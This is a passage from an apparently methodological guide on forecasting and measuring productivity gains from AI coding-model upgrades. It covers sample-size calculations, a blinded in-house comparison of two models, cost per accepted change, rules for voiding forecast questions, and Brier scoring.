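The first two rows use the merge rate of Hua's developers. The formula uses the starting rate for both groups, and using the improved rate for the second group would lower the first two figures to about 7,450 and 1,680.

Changes by the same person aren't independent, because a developer who merges everything will do so with any model. Hua measured an intraclass correlation of 0.42, meaning that 42% of the variation in merging comes from differences between developers. If the two groups contain different people and each person contributes *m* changes, the required number of changes is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.42. At six changes each, the multiplier is 3.1, so detecting a 1-point rise would take about 25,000 changes from 4,200 developers in each group.

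Following the same developers through an upgrade removes lasting differences between them from the comparison. Even then, Hua estimates that detecting a 3-point change takes 650 to 1,500 developers, which implies 5,900 to 13,500 for a 1-point change. The five main upgrades Hua studied had 1,208 developers in total.

A null result from a small study shouldn't settle a question as "no". Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an upgrade raises the merge rate by 2 points, and otherwise expects no change. A study with 500 independent changes per group then finds no significant rise. A study of that size would miss a true 2-point gain 72% of the time, so the probability should fall only from 30% to 24%. The same finding from 2,040 changes per group should lower the probability from 30% to 8%.

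The arbiter can settle a question about a true effect as "no" when the study's whole confidence interval lies below the threshold. By that rule, Hua's main analysis of the upgrades rules out an average rise of 1 point in the merge rate, because its interval ends at +0.2 points. The analysis that gives each developer equal weight and subtracts the change among those who didn't switch can't rule out that rise, because its interval extends to +2.5 points. The data on weekly output can't rule out a 5% gain, because their interval extends to +10.2%. The question has to name the analysis in advance, because the arbiter's choice of analysis could otherwise determine the answer.

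Larger gains from a lower base take far fewer jobs to detect. If a design agency's clients accepted the models' work at their Remote Labor Index rates, 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 56 jobs per model would be enough to detect the difference.

### A test on the company's own work

The software company can test both models on 150 of its own tasks in about three weeks, so it doesn't have to wait for a published study.

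Someone draws the tasks at random from last quarter's finished tickets before anyone runs either model. If staff nominated the tasks, they would tend to suggest ones they found interesting or expected the new model to solve. Each model starts from a copy of the project as it stood before the human fix. Recent tickets from private projects are unlikely to be in either model's training data.

The team first tries both models on ten other tickets and adjusts the instructions for each model, since instructions written for the old one may not suit the new one. It then keeps the instructions, the harness and the effort setting unchanged until the test is over.

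Both models attempt every ticket. Two programmers each review one attempt per ticket, and a coin toss decides who gets which model's attempt. Nobody sees both attempts, because a second review of the same problem would go faster. The reviewers apply the company's normal standard to accept the change or send it back, and they log the minutes they spend.

A script removes model names and the credit lines that coding tools add. At the end, the reviewers guess which model wrote each change. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed and their expectations may have influenced the marks.

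Suppose the reviewers accept only the new model's attempt on 20% of tickets and only the old model's on 8%, a lead of 12 points. The paired formula from the check on announced gains then gives

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.28 − 0.12²)/0.12² ≈ 145

so 150 tickets are enough to detect a lead of that size, but not one of 3 points. At half an hour per review, the 300 reviews take 150 hours of staff time.

The company also needs a stopping rule. If it checked the results after every 30 tickets and stopped at the first significant difference, it would wrongly pick a winner between two equally good models about 14% of the time instead of 5%. The simplest rule is to finish all 150 tickets and look once. If the company wants to be able to stop early, it can check once at the halfway point and stop only if one model leads by more than 3.3 standard errors. The test also ends if a developer withdraws or changes either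 model.

The result has to include cost. Walker points out that if a request costs $1.00 and succeeds 80% of the time, each success costs $1.25. The cost of an accepted change can be calculated the same way, with review time included. Suppose an attempt costs $4 with the old model and $8 with the new one, and each review costs $40 in staff time. If reviewers accept 60% of the old model's attempts and 72% of the new one's, an accepted change costs $44/0.60, or $73, with the old model and $48/0.72, or $67, with the new one. The new model is cheaper per accepted change even though each attempt costs twice as much. In a company that barely reviews its code, the old model would be cheaper.

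METR lists fixed-task experiments among the designs it may use in future. A company comparing two models also avoids much of METR's recruitment trouble, because nobody has to work without AI. But fixed tasks leave out the jobs programmers now avoid, so the forecast for output should stay well short of certainty even if one model clearly wins.

### Replaced models, unfinished studies and void questions

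Developers now replace models faster than researchers can finish trials. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Within a month of a model's peak on Vercel's gateway, three in four teams using it have moved to another, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. Clubic adds that the gateway exists to make switching easy, so other customers may stay longer.

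A question about a single model should therefore usually close within two or three months. It should also specify whether an update under the same name counts as the same model. Forecasters can instead ask about the best model a developer offers on a given date. That question still works if the developer replaces its models, but it measures progress over a period rather than the result of one launch.

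The forecast question also needs a rule for studies that are unfinished at the deadline. Suppose a trial has a 60% chance of reporting by the deadline and, if it reports by then, a 30% chance of showing the gain. If an unfinished trial counts as "no", the right forecast is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. If it voids the question, the right forecast is 30%.

Forecasters might have been asked on 9 June 2026 whether developers would merge more of their changes with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.8 over the following 30 days. Fable 5 was suspended and customers lost access after three days, so the arbiter should have voided the question. Hua's study later used the suspension to estimate the model's effect, but settling the original question with that estimate would have meant answering a different one.

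The arbiter should not void a question because the result is disappointing or because a newer model has made the question less interesting. Suppose a forecaster gives 75% to ten events and six of them happen. If the arbiter voids two of the four failures without good reason, six of the remaining eight events happened, and the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. Where possible, the arbiter should decide whether a question is void before seeing the result, and should publish the number of voided questions with the scores.

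### Scoring

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The company forecast 30% at launch. Say its own test then favours the new model and it moves to 52%. If weekly merged changes rise by 6%, the answer is "yes", and the two forecasts score

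(0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 and (0.52 − 1)² ≈ 0.23

If they rise by only 3%, the answer is "no", and the scores are 0.09 and 0.27. The update was equally reasonable in both cases, although it looks wise in one and foolish in the other.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% and reports 30% can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 10% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better.

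A series of forecasts can reveal whether the probabilities are right. If a forecaster gives each of 40 independent events a 30% chance, about 12 should happen, and the number should usually fall between 6 and 18. If 20 happen, the forecaster's probabilities are too low. Four questions about the same launch aren't independent, because one unusually good model can settle them all the same way.

A series of forecasts also helps show which forecasters can tell good launches from bad ones. Suppose 12 of 40 events happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster says 60% for 15 of the events, of which nine happen, and 12% for the other 25, of which three happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better (lower) average of 0.156, because the probabilities separate the likely events from the unlikely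 ones.

The forecaster should record the probability before and after each update, along with the step and the field of work. Forecasts of reproduction may be well calibrated while forecasts of output are consistently too high, and an average of the two would hide the error. The forecaster can also use these records to test the table at the start of this section. If, over several dozen launches, forecasts score worse after early reviews than just before them, the forecaster is giving the reviews too much weight.
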